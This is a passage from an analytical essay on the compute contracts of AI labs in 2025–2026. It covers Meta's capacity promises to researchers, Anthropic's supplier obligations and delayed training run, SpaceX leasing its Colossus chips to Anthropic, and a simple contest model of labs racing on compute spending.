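| Debt at the end of the quarter | $28.8 billion | $83.7 billion |

Meta still had slightly more cash than debt in mid-2026, so it was not in financial trouble, but it could hardly increase its spending further without outside money. The day before its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas.

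The headline capacities are also less firm than they sound. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said in July 2025 that the company has to build data centre shells and networks in advance, but orders servers, the largest part of the cost, only when it needs them. At Huang's estimate, Hyperion's five gigawatts would cost $250 billion. If servers made up 60% of that, Meta could finish the buildings with $150 billion still uncommitted. A year later Li said that Meta wanted as much capacity as it could get in 2026 and 2027, but would wait until it knew more to decide on servers for 2028 and beyond. Meta's promise is therefore much weaker for researchers who joined for the long term than for those who care about the next two years.

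The larger weakness is that Meta could break its promise to researchers without cancelling anything, by giving the chips to its advertising and feed teams. By July 2026 it could also sell capacity, since other companies were offering significantly more than Meta had paid for it. Li said Meta's long-term demand for compute should hold whether or not its models were at the frontier, which should reassure investors more than researchers.

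So far Meta seems to have kept its promise. In October 2025 Zuckerberg described the apps and advertising business as "compute-starved" because so much capacity was going to future projects, and Li said the lab's needs were growing faster than those of any other part of the company. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said a substantial amount of compute still went to training models, and that selling all of it for a short-term profit would be foolish. For recruits, these choices are stronger evidence than the buildings because Meta gave up advertising revenue or a profitable sale to make them, though they are harder for an outsider to verify.

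### Whether recruits make it harder to slow down

A lab that hires researchers by promising scale may lose them, and their knowledge, to competitors when it stops scaling. Slowing down would then set the lab back by more than the delay itself. This could commit Meta to scaling even though its contracts and buildings don't, because an advertising team can use spare chips but can't easily use spare frontier researchers.

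Meta's behaviour in 2026 is consistent with this. In January it forecast capital spending of up to $135 billion for the year, compared with $72 billion in 2025, and cited infrastructure and talent (Fortune, 2026). In May it cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, while its pay bill kept rising because of the AI specialists it had hired. In the third quarter its operating income fell 37% from a year earlier while capital spending nearly doubled, although legal settlements also reduced profit (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta then raised its outlook for AI spending again, and its shares fell 3% (Moadel, 2026, *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*).

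But a company that simply believed in its AI products would have done the same. Yu and Tulloch also left while spending was rising fast, so continued scaling doesn't guarantee that people stay, and a slowdown might change less than the argument predicts. Meta could stop adding compute and still keep its promise of compute per researcher if it also stopped adding researchers. The argument can't be properly tested until Meta slows down, which it has not yet done.

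Recruits can also push labs toward responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many people joined his company because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost without fail become much more interested in the practice. He names no company or practice, and the claim reflects well on his own company. The mechanism is plausible, though, because Meta also relied on labs competing to offer whatever the people they want to hire care about.

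If both accounts are right, how much a lab loses by slowing down depends on whom it has already hired. Researchers who joined to run the largest experiments would see a pause as a broken promise, while those who joined for the lab's caution might see it as what they were promised. Even a lab that hired for caution has a reason to buy a great deal of compute. Amodei thinks a company has more influence over its rivals' practices when it is ahead of them, though he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

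## Anthropic: capacity that must be paid for, and a training run delayed anyway

Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has tried to stay ahead of its rivals while being careful, and it has signed contracts worth about $900 billion. In October 2026 it published a prospectus, which a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public, and it amended the filing on 2 and 10 November. Investors needed to know what Anthropic owed, so it disclosed amounts and exit terms of a kind that OpenAI has kept private.

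On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Pretraining is a model's first and usually largest training run. If huge compute bills force a lab to keep training, Anthropic should have found it very hard to delay this run.

### What Anthropic owes each supplier

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The table combines the prospectus terms reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Sean and Zinner, 2026) with the lease figures in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

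| Supplier | Amount | Period | What would release Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | A serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | A serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or, for part of the contract, capacity it has not delivered |
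| Google and others (Google's AI chips) | Estimated at $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | The amount depends on delivery, prices and conditions of use |
| Broadcom and other partners (leases) | $125.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five years | Not public |

The three cloud contracts are "non-cancelable" in the sense that Anthropic can't end them just because it wants less compute. If it had spent only $100 billion with Google by July 2033, it would have to pay Google the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to certain adjustments. Amazon's contract works the same way.

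The exceptions protect Anthropic if a supplier fails, but they do little for a lab that has ordered too much compute. Anthropic can drop any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, and it may get the chance, because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late. A lab with too much compute could use this exception only if its supplier were late.

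Anthropic has kept more freedom over chips it has not yet ordered. It is setting up its own data centres through partners, who find the sites and power and run the buildings while Anthropic leases the equipment. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to secure the buildings early and put off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Meta does the same with its servers.

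Broadcom, which supplies many of the chips, has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to rent them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. A dollar borrowed this way would grow to a debt of $1.54 after five years. Deferring the interest makes a lease easier to afford in its early years, but the growing debt makes it harder to leave later.

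Google and Amazon attach conditions to their funding. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more, but it can withhold money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses certain targets. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares and will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Like AMD's warrant for OpenAI, these terms reward a lab for growing. Zinner notes that Anthropic has so far beaten Google's revenue targets.

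### Why the published totals differ

In less than seven weeks, the press reported totals for Anthropic's commitments ranging from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

| Total | When it became public | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $518 billion | 29 September | Compute that Anthropic largely cannot cancel, according to an early account of the prospectus |
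| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud contracts with the main suppliers |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts with various suppliers, plus the estimate for Google's chips |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | The $475 billion plus equipment leases and, apparently, Google's chips |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases signed by then |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated |

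The $518 billion figure comes from Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*, and the $475 billion figure from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Kahn's figure includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which is exactly the sum of the three cloud minimums in the October prospectus and the $120.5 billion ceiling of the SpaceX agreement. Either side can end that agreement early, so Anthropic could end up paying less than the $475 billion that Kahn describes as its minimum commitment.

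Kahn probably reached the larger figure, $750 billion, by adding $125.2 billion of rent and the top estimate of $150 billion for Google's chips to $475 billion, which gives $750.2 billion. Forlini's total overlaps heavily with Kahn's, so adding the two together would count much of the same money twice.

The most complete figure for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of it falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. In October, Anthropic left its estimate for Google's chips out of its table of obligations. If the $900.9 billion also excludes that estimate, the full amount is more than $1 trillion.

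Some of this money may never be paid. When the total was $895.4 billion, Anthropic classed $213.8 billion of it as commitments that could be terminated or that depended on conditions the supplier had not yet met, such as securing financing, a building or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of a contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Nscale, another cloud company, has promised only its best efforts to raise the money it needs.

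These conditions complicate the idea that compute contracts bind most tightly in a slump. Lenders would pull back from data centres, some suppliers would fail to build, and Anthropic would escape part of its obligations just when it wanted to. The minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would remain, because those companies can pay for construction themselves. Very little of the relief would come soon, since only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls in the year after September 2026.

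### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion under these contracts in the year after 30 September 2026. Its revenue from July to September was $16.956 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $67.8 billion, which would not cover the compute bill, even before salaries and other expenses.

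The contracts also commit Anthropic to paying about 80% more than it was spending in the third quarter of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost it $9.9 billion that quarter, or about $39 billion a year. Accounting costs don't match payments exactly, but the gap is far too large for timing alone to explain.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline.

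Anthropic's customers have committed far less money to it than it has committed to its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than a sixth of its compute bill for the following year. It has been offering discounts to businesses that agree to minimum payments over several years, which would pass on some of the risk it has accepted from its suppliers.

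So far customers have stayed and spent more. Those who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, and about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million a year. But growth has slowed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters and by $5.4 billion between the second and third.

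Fixed bills magnify the effect on profit of both rising and falling revenue. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue, mainly because revenue had grown faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. If growth stopped, those fixed bills would hurt profit instead. A 10% fall in revenue would cost Anthropic about $6.8 billion a year, and it could recover very little of that by cutting its long-term compute.

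This gives Anthropic a reason to keep revenue that it might otherwise turn away. The company estimates that customers who broke its usage policy accounted for 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement would reduce that revenue while the compute bill stayed the same. There is no evidence that the bill has made Anthropic more lenient, but pressure from fixed costs could affect decisions like this well before it affected decisions about whether to train a model.

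### Planning for low growth

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans its compute orders around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes, so that it can pay its bills if demand disappoints.

A company that plans this way will usually run short of capacity and have to rent more at the last minute. Anthropic did so in the third quarter of 2026, when it used $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it said cost significantly more than long-term compute. At the prices in Cape Fear Advisors' earlier comparison of contracts, the same capacity under a contract of five years or more would have cost at most about $2.3 billion.

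The difference, at least $2.7 billion in a single quarter, roughly measures the cost of avoiding overcommitment. It is also more than enough to explain Anthropic's move from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, although $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations also contributed.

Amodei spoke before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google and Amazon, so his description may no longer fit. One way to check is to consider what would happen if growth disappointed. At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. In November it sold shares to the public for about $91.6 billion, before fees, and to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia, for another $26.0 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these holdings and proceeds total about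 $249.5 billion.

Anthropic's costs, excluding compute and the donation charges, ran at about $22.6 billion a year in the third quarter. The table shows how long its money would last if those costs stay at that level, it buys no compute beyond what it has already signed for, and the bills due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 are spread evenly, at about $117 billion a year.

| Revenue after September 2026 | Shortfall in the first year | When the money runs out |
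|---|---|---|
| Growth fades quickly, and revenue levels off at about $84 billion a year | $12 billion | After 2030, with about $56 billion left at the end of that year |
| Revenue stays at $67.8 billion a year | $26 billion | Late 2030 |
| Revenue halves at once | $59 billion | Mid-2029 |

The first row uses the slowdown path that Cape Fear Advisors calculated for the next four quarters, in which growth falls by about two-thirds each quarter and revenue totals $81.7 billion. If revenue instead kept growing at its third-quarter rate, it would total $193.6 billion over the same period, and the compute bill would be little more than a third of that.

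These calculations are rough. Anthropic would cut other costs in a slump and might escape some of the conditional contracts, which would make the money last longer. It also has $14.8 billion of unused credit. But it would probably have to cut its prices to keep customers, and a loss of confidence could make further borrowing expensive.

Even so, the contracts leave Anthropic more financial room than the headline total suggests. Anthropic would need revenue of about $140 billion a year, roughly double its third-quarter rate, to break even between late 2027 and 2030 without touching its savings. But it could survive for about four years with no growth. This fits Amodei's claim that Anthropic plans to be able to pay its bills in a bad scenario. It also means Anthropic was not under immediate financial pressure in late 2026 to train or release any particular model.

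Most of that safety comes from investors' money. Those investors paid for growth, but they have limited ways to insist on it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses a majority of the board, and Anthropic's founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders who dislike a delay can't vote the management out, but they can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again.

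The suppliers who bought shares in Anthropic have mixed interests. They sell compute, so they want Anthropic to use more of it. But if Anthropic failed, they would lose money as both shareholders and creditors, so they have a stronger reason than suppliers without shares to accept lower payments in a crisis. Similarly, the third person in Schelling's house sale might call off the bet to protect his own investment.

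### A pledge to pause, and why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic had once made a commitment in the opposite direction, promising to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. The promise was in the original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic removed the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

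Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone and that promises by one company alone made little sense while its competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also pointed out that governments had been slow to regulate AI and that tests often could not establish whether a model was dangerous. It said that under the new policy it would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

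The timing fits a less flattering explanation. Anthropic dropped a promise that might have left a great deal of compute idle just before it signed contracts for more, with Google in March and Amazon in April. A lender or supplier might well have worried about a customer whose own rules could stop it from training its next product.

But Anthropic would owe the minimum payments whether or not it paused, and it could still use its capacity to serve customers during a pause, so the old promise didn't obviously conflict with the new contracts. Anthropic's argument about competitors also makes sense for a lab with no long-term contracts. The contracts may have made the promise less comfortable to keep, but the timing alone is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped it because of them.

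Anthropic could rewrite its own pledge whenever it was willing to accept the criticism, but it needs Google's consent to reduce what it owes Google. A lab that makes both kinds of promise is therefore bound far more tightly to pay for compute than to stop using it.

The changed policy still matters to investors. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, which Rijo explains would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic gave prospective shareholders this warning in the same document where it told them its revenue had to grow rapidly.

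### The delayed training run

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

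The compute bill gives an upper bound on what the delay cost. At the average rate for the year, six weeks of the $70.7 billion bill is about $8.2 billion. Anthropic would have wasted that much only if it had left every chip idle, and the true figure must be much lower.

For one thing, the bills rise during the year as suppliers deliver more capacity, so six weeks in December and January cost less than the average. Customers also kept using the models. In the first half of 2026, serving them accounted for about $2.4 billion of the roughly $9 billion spent on compute and infrastructure. If the proportions were similar in December, about $6 billion of the $8.2 billion would have gone to research, training and other uses, and much of that work continued.

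Anthropic could also use the spare chips. It had been paying extra for short-term compute because it didn't have enough, so customers and researchers were probably waiting for any capacity the delay freed up. And if the spending minimums with Google and Amazon apply to the whole term of each contract rather than to each year, Anthropic could use less for six weeks and make up the spending later without owing a penalty.

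Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it delays the training run, so the cost of waiting is the revenue that the new model would have earned by arriving six weeks sooner. If the model would have raised revenue by a fifth, the delay would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in sales at the third-quarter rate, plus whatever it lost from customers who switched to a competitor. The halt to general releases may have cost it more in the short run, because a finished model has already used its training compute and could start earning money immediately.

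The delay is good evidence against the simplest form of lock-in, in which a lab that has promised to pay for chips has no choice but to train on them. Anthropic had about $900 billion of obligations and had just told investors that it needed to grow rapidly, yet it postponed the run when no accident or government order forced it to. OpenAI also shelved a model while facing enormous bills.

The delay is weaker evidence about what a lab would do when short of money. Anthropic had already sold its shares when Amodei announced the delay, and it had more cash than it could need for a year or more. If he had announced it three weeks earlier, investors could have offered a lower price. A company with a few months of cash left might have decided differently under the same contracts.

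The six-week delay may also have had too little effect to test the contracts. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. The median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, less than a tenth of its length, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods while they wait, and then start the run with better ones.

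Another of Amodei's steps impressed Lifland more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, the group expects the waits would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Each wait is shorter than six weeks, but Anthropic would repeat it with every model, and it would slow the research itself.

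These forecasts depend on assumptions about how much AI will speed up research, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The group also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it was always likely to find six weeks inadequate. But its estimate is consistent with the financial arithmetic. The delay had little effect on progress and cost Anthropic little because nearly everything except one training run continued.

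Amodei doesn't present the delay as the start of a pause. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't cite the company's bills as a reason to continue, but a chief executive who felt trapped by his contracts would have little reason to tell his new shareholders.

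A much longer delay would put more strain on Anthropic, probably from its customers before its suppliers. Businesses that pay by use could move to a better model within days. If half of the revenue went with them, Anthropic's savings would still last until about 2029, but it might lose access to other money much sooner. Google's revenue targets cover twelve months, so a six-week delay would barely change the total. If Anthropic fell behind for a year, however, Google could withhold up to $20 billion in financing when Anthropic needed it most. That amount could be as low as $10 billion if Google's share purchase in November reduced it.

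## SpaceX: leasing its capacity to a rival lab

When Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026, it rented much of what it needed from SpaceX, a competitor. Elon Musk's rocket company had bought his AI company xAI in February, which had built two large data centres in the Memphis area, Colossus and Colossus II, for its Grok models. By May SpaceX was leasing much of that capacity to Anthropic, so owning the chips had not committed it to using them for its own models.

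### Built quickly for Grok

xAI brought the first chips at Colossus online in 122 days by reusing an old factory, and those at Colossus II in 91 days, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A 100-megawatt data centre on a new site usually takes about two years. By June 2026 the two sites together provided about one gigawatt.

SpaceX told investors that owning its compute let it train Grok faster and more cheaply, without waiting for suppliers. It predicted that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack", meaning chips, data centres and power.

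The build-out cost far more than Grok earned. SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X, spent $12.7 billion on capital projects in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a quarter in which it had revenue of $0.8 billion. Some of the equipment came through Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* puts SpaceX's lease obligations to Valor at more than $20 billion. According to crypto.news, SpaceX's auditors concluded that the transactions were really loans, so the company recorded about $9 billion of them as debt.

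These debts commit SpaceX to paying for the chips, but it can raise the money by renting them out as well as by selling access to Grok. It also had reason to want rental income soon. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the company's cash fell by $8.9 billion in the first quarter, to $15.9 billion. At that rate the cash would have run out in less than six months, although SpaceX was about to go public and hoped to raise $75 billion.

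### The agreements with Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus. The arrangement then expanded on several occasions. The table draws on SpaceX's filing, on 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) for September, and on Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), which compares the two companies' accounts.

| Terms as of | What Anthropic rents | Price | When either side can leave |
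|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | All of Colossus, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips | Not given | Not given |
| June 2026 | About 325,000 chips across both sites | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion | On 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| September 2026 | Not given | Up to $84.5 billion | On 90 days' notice |
| October 2026 | Not given | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything in December | On 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

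Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could exit one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. The six months from December through May would cost $18.6 billion at the full rate, so Anthropic's firm commitment from December is at most about 15% of the $120.5 billion headline figure.

Leaving would have other costs. In June, Rolfes (2026) estimated in *Anthropic*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, technical changes and slower service. That was about two and a half to four months' rent at the time. The move would probably cost more now because Anthropic rents more capacity.

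SpaceX can also use the exit clause to take its chips back. On 28 May Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* quotes him as adding, "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". The lease therefore brought in money without requiring SpaceX to give up training for good.

SpaceX relied on the same clause when the US securities regulator asked whether it should publish the contracts. A company must usually file any contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that the rule didn't apply, because either side could leave and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models.

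The claim that SpaceX did not depend on Anthropic became harder to defend as the lease grew. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, cites a Bloomberg report that identifies the customer as Anthropic. SpaceX's AI business made its first profit in the same quarter.

### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

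Colossus had turned out to be poorly suited to training Grok. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in the connections to its other data centres. Colossus combined several generations of Nvidia chips, and in a large training run thousands of chips work in step, so the faster ones wait for the slowest. SpaceX moved Grok's training to Colossus II, which left many chips at the older site idle, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026).

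Mixed chips are less of a problem for inference (running a finished model to answer customers' requests) because each request needs only a small group of chips. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said the company would use Colossus for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). The site was therefore probably worth more to Anthropic, which had customers waiting, than to SpaceX.

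SpaceX also leased out part of Colossus II, where it was training its own models. Technical trouble at Colossus doesn't explain that decision, but a shortage of researchers may be part of the reason. 虎嗅网 reports that xAI's pretraining team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five by mid-May 2026, and that eight of the company's co-founders had left. Someone had also deleted important training data by mistake. Meta had hired researchers by promising them chips, but SpaceX had lost many of the people who knew how to use the chips it already had.

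### How much of the cost SpaceX can recover

The cost of building the leased capacity gives a rough idea of how far the lease reduced SpaceX's sunk costs. The 325,000 chips in the June agreement probably draw about 500 megawatts, which would cost $25 billion to build at Huang's estimate of $50 million a megawatt, though SpaceX says it builds more cheaply than others.

If Anthropic stayed until May 2029, it would pay about $45 billion, well over the construction cost even after substantial spending on power and staff. If it left as early as the June terms allowed, it would pay at most $7.5 billion, or 30% of the construction cost, and SpaceX would have to find another tenant or use the chips itself. The lease therefore guaranteed only a small part of the construction cost, and recovering the rest depended on demand for compute staying strong.

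In the titanium dioxide example, an incumbent that could recover 80% of its costs no longer kept its rival out, so a lab that sees Colossus earning such high rents has little reason to assume that SpaceX will use it to compete. Outsiders also can't tell from the number of chips at Memphis whose models those chips are training.

Google has since agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, will also pay $150 million a month through 2029. Together with Anthropic's full rate, these contracts would bring in about $50 billion a year.

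### When resale stops working

SpaceX can charge these rents because compute is scarce. In mid-2026 OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the shortage was forcing "hard decisions on what models we actually train", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. Meta and Oracle were also seeing strong demand for their capacity.

Financing for new capacity looked weaker by the end of October. Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres, and predicted that few of the 200 or more smaller firms renting out AI chips would survive (杨, *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*). He was comparing these firms with SpaceX, which has rockets and satellites to fall back on, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

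Tighter lending doesn't mean rents have fallen. If these firms build less, existing chips could stay scarce for longer. But lenders may be holding back because they expect rents to fall, and a failed firm's creditors might rent out its chips cheaply.

Resale is least dependable when every lab cuts back at once. If only SpaceX needs fewer chips, Anthropic and Google can take them. If all three need fewer because customers are spending less, Anthropic and Google can give notice just as SpaceX loses its own use for the capacity. Anthropic pays $3.1 billion a month, more than three times what Google pays, so SpaceX would struggle to replace that income in a weak market.

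Chips also lose value as better ones arrive. A data centre has a limited supply of power, so an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to do more work. The June terms came to roughly $30 million a year for each megawatt. If new chips did three times as much work per megawatt and were plentiful enough to cut the price of computing by two-thirds, a megawatt of the old ones would earn about $10 million a year, and the electricity bill would be the same.

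Existing rents may already reflect some difference in chip quality. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month per chip, while Google's contract works out to about $8,400. Google may be getting newer chips, since Colossus contains many older ones. It may also have agreed to worse terms, or be paying for more equipment around each chip.

Oracle has rented out old chips again at higher prices, which suggests that scarcity has so far affected rental prices more than age has. A lab that counts on renting out its chips later is betting that this will continue.

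### Who uses the chips instead

Leasing out its chips lets a lab scale back without paying for idle hardware, but the tenant can use those chips to move faster. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue from Anthropic was about $5.0 billion, nearly the same amount Anthropic spent on short-term compute that quarter. SpaceX therefore probably supplied nearly all of that compute, which accounted for about half of Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure.

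Leasing Colossus can help Anthropic train models even though the company planned to use it to serve customers. Forlini reports that Anthropic has software that divides its work among different suppliers and kinds of chip. Serving requests from Memphis can therefore free chips elsewhere for research or training.

If a lab decided to train less because of safety concerns and leased its spare chips to a competitor, it would lose little money, but the field as a whole might slow down very little. The field could even speed up if the competitor used the chips better, as Anthropic probably did with the idle part of Colossus. The lab could forbid the competitor to train on the leased chips, but a competitor with several suppliers could train elsewhere.

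If all the leading labs agreed to train less, the field would slow down more than if one lab did so alone, but each lab would recover less of its compute spending by reselling capacity. The labs could still use chips to serve customers, and might rent some to companies outside the agreement. But serving customers accounted for only about a quarter of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If that share is typical, a joint halt to training would leave far more chips than customers needed, at least at first.

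Resale can also encourage labs to build more, because a lab that expects to find tenants risks less by ordering too many chips. SpaceX kept expanding after it leased out Colossus. 凤凰网 reports that Musk wanted more than a million chips online by the end of 2026, and that SpaceX expected to earn $300 billion to $500 billion from AI infrastructure once it had ten gigawatts.

### SpaceX's own models after the lease

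SpaceX kept developing models. In its June filing, it said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II and had enough capacity for its own work and its customers. It expected future models to have several trillion parameters, the values a model learns during training.

SpaceX also turned to Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, for help with coding models. In April it agreed to give Cursor access to its chips and to work with it on improving Grok. SpaceX could then either buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares or pay $10 billion in fees. It has since signed a merger agreement, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX wants to use Cursor's data on how programmers use AI for training. It would have had less reason to make such a large purchase if it planned only to rent out chips.

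SpaceX probably has plenty of compute left for this work. If the extra capacity Anthropic ordered after June costs as much per chip as Google's, it amounts to about 220,000 chips, which would bring the total SpaceX rents out to roughly 670,000. If SpaceX reached Musk's target of a million chips, it would keep about 330,000, slightly more than Anthropic rented under the June terms.

Even so, the October agreements suggest that SpaceX did not expect to need the leased chips soon. In May Musk had stressed that he might want them back. By October SpaceX had agreed to supply far more capacity and had postponed the earliest date it could give notice to January 2027.

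## Do rivals retreat or match? Race models and the record of 2025 and 2026

A company that sells pigment, or one that rents out chips as SpaceX does, usually has reason to build less when a rival adds capacity. But AI labs also compete in something closer to a race, in which most of the reward goes to whoever has the best models. A rival's new data centre lowers a lab's chance of coming first, and the lab can win back some of that chance by spending more, so it may expand in response.

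### A contest for one prize

Suppose two labs compete for a prize, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending on compute. If one lab spends x, a rival that values the prize at V and spends y expects to gain V·y/(x + y) − y. The rival keeps spending until another dollar adds less than a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens at y = √(V·x) − x.

If both labs value the prize at $400 billion, each spends $100 billion and expects to gain $100 billion (half of the prize, minus its spending). If one lab instead signs contracts that commit it to spending $150 billion, the rival's best response is to spend about $95 billion. The extra $50 billion therefore deters only about $5 billion of the rival's spending. The first lab's chance of winning rises to 61%, but its expected gain slips to about $95 billion because the better odds are worth less than the extra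 spending. The rival's expected gain falls to $60 billion.

A larger commitment backfires if the first lab still values the prize at 400 but its rival values it at 900. The rival spends about 162 when the first lab spends 50, and 200 when the first lab spends 100. Doubling its spending therefore lowers the first lab's expected gain from 44 to 33.

A rival can behave this way without caring more about winning. If a lab values the prize at 400 but expects customers to cover 56% of its compute bill, each dollar of compute costs it 44 cents, and it spends as if the prize were worth about 900. Google and Meta, whose other businesses can use spare chips, may be in this position relative to OpenAI and Anthropic.

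As the first lab spends more, the rival's spending first rises and then falls. A rival with a prize of 900 spends the most, 225, when the first lab also spends 225, and it stops spending only when the first lab spends 900. A lab that is ahead matches its rival to protect its lead, while a lab that is behind retreats because each dollar buys it too little chance of winning. In the terms of Bulow and colleagues, compute is a strategic complement for the lab that is ahead and a strategic substitute for the one behind.

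### When committing first pays

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, studied what happens when one contestant can commit before the others choose. With two unequal contestants, a favourite that commits first spends more than it would if both chose at the same time, and an underdog that commits first spends less. The table applies this to the contest above and also shows contests with three and five equal labs.

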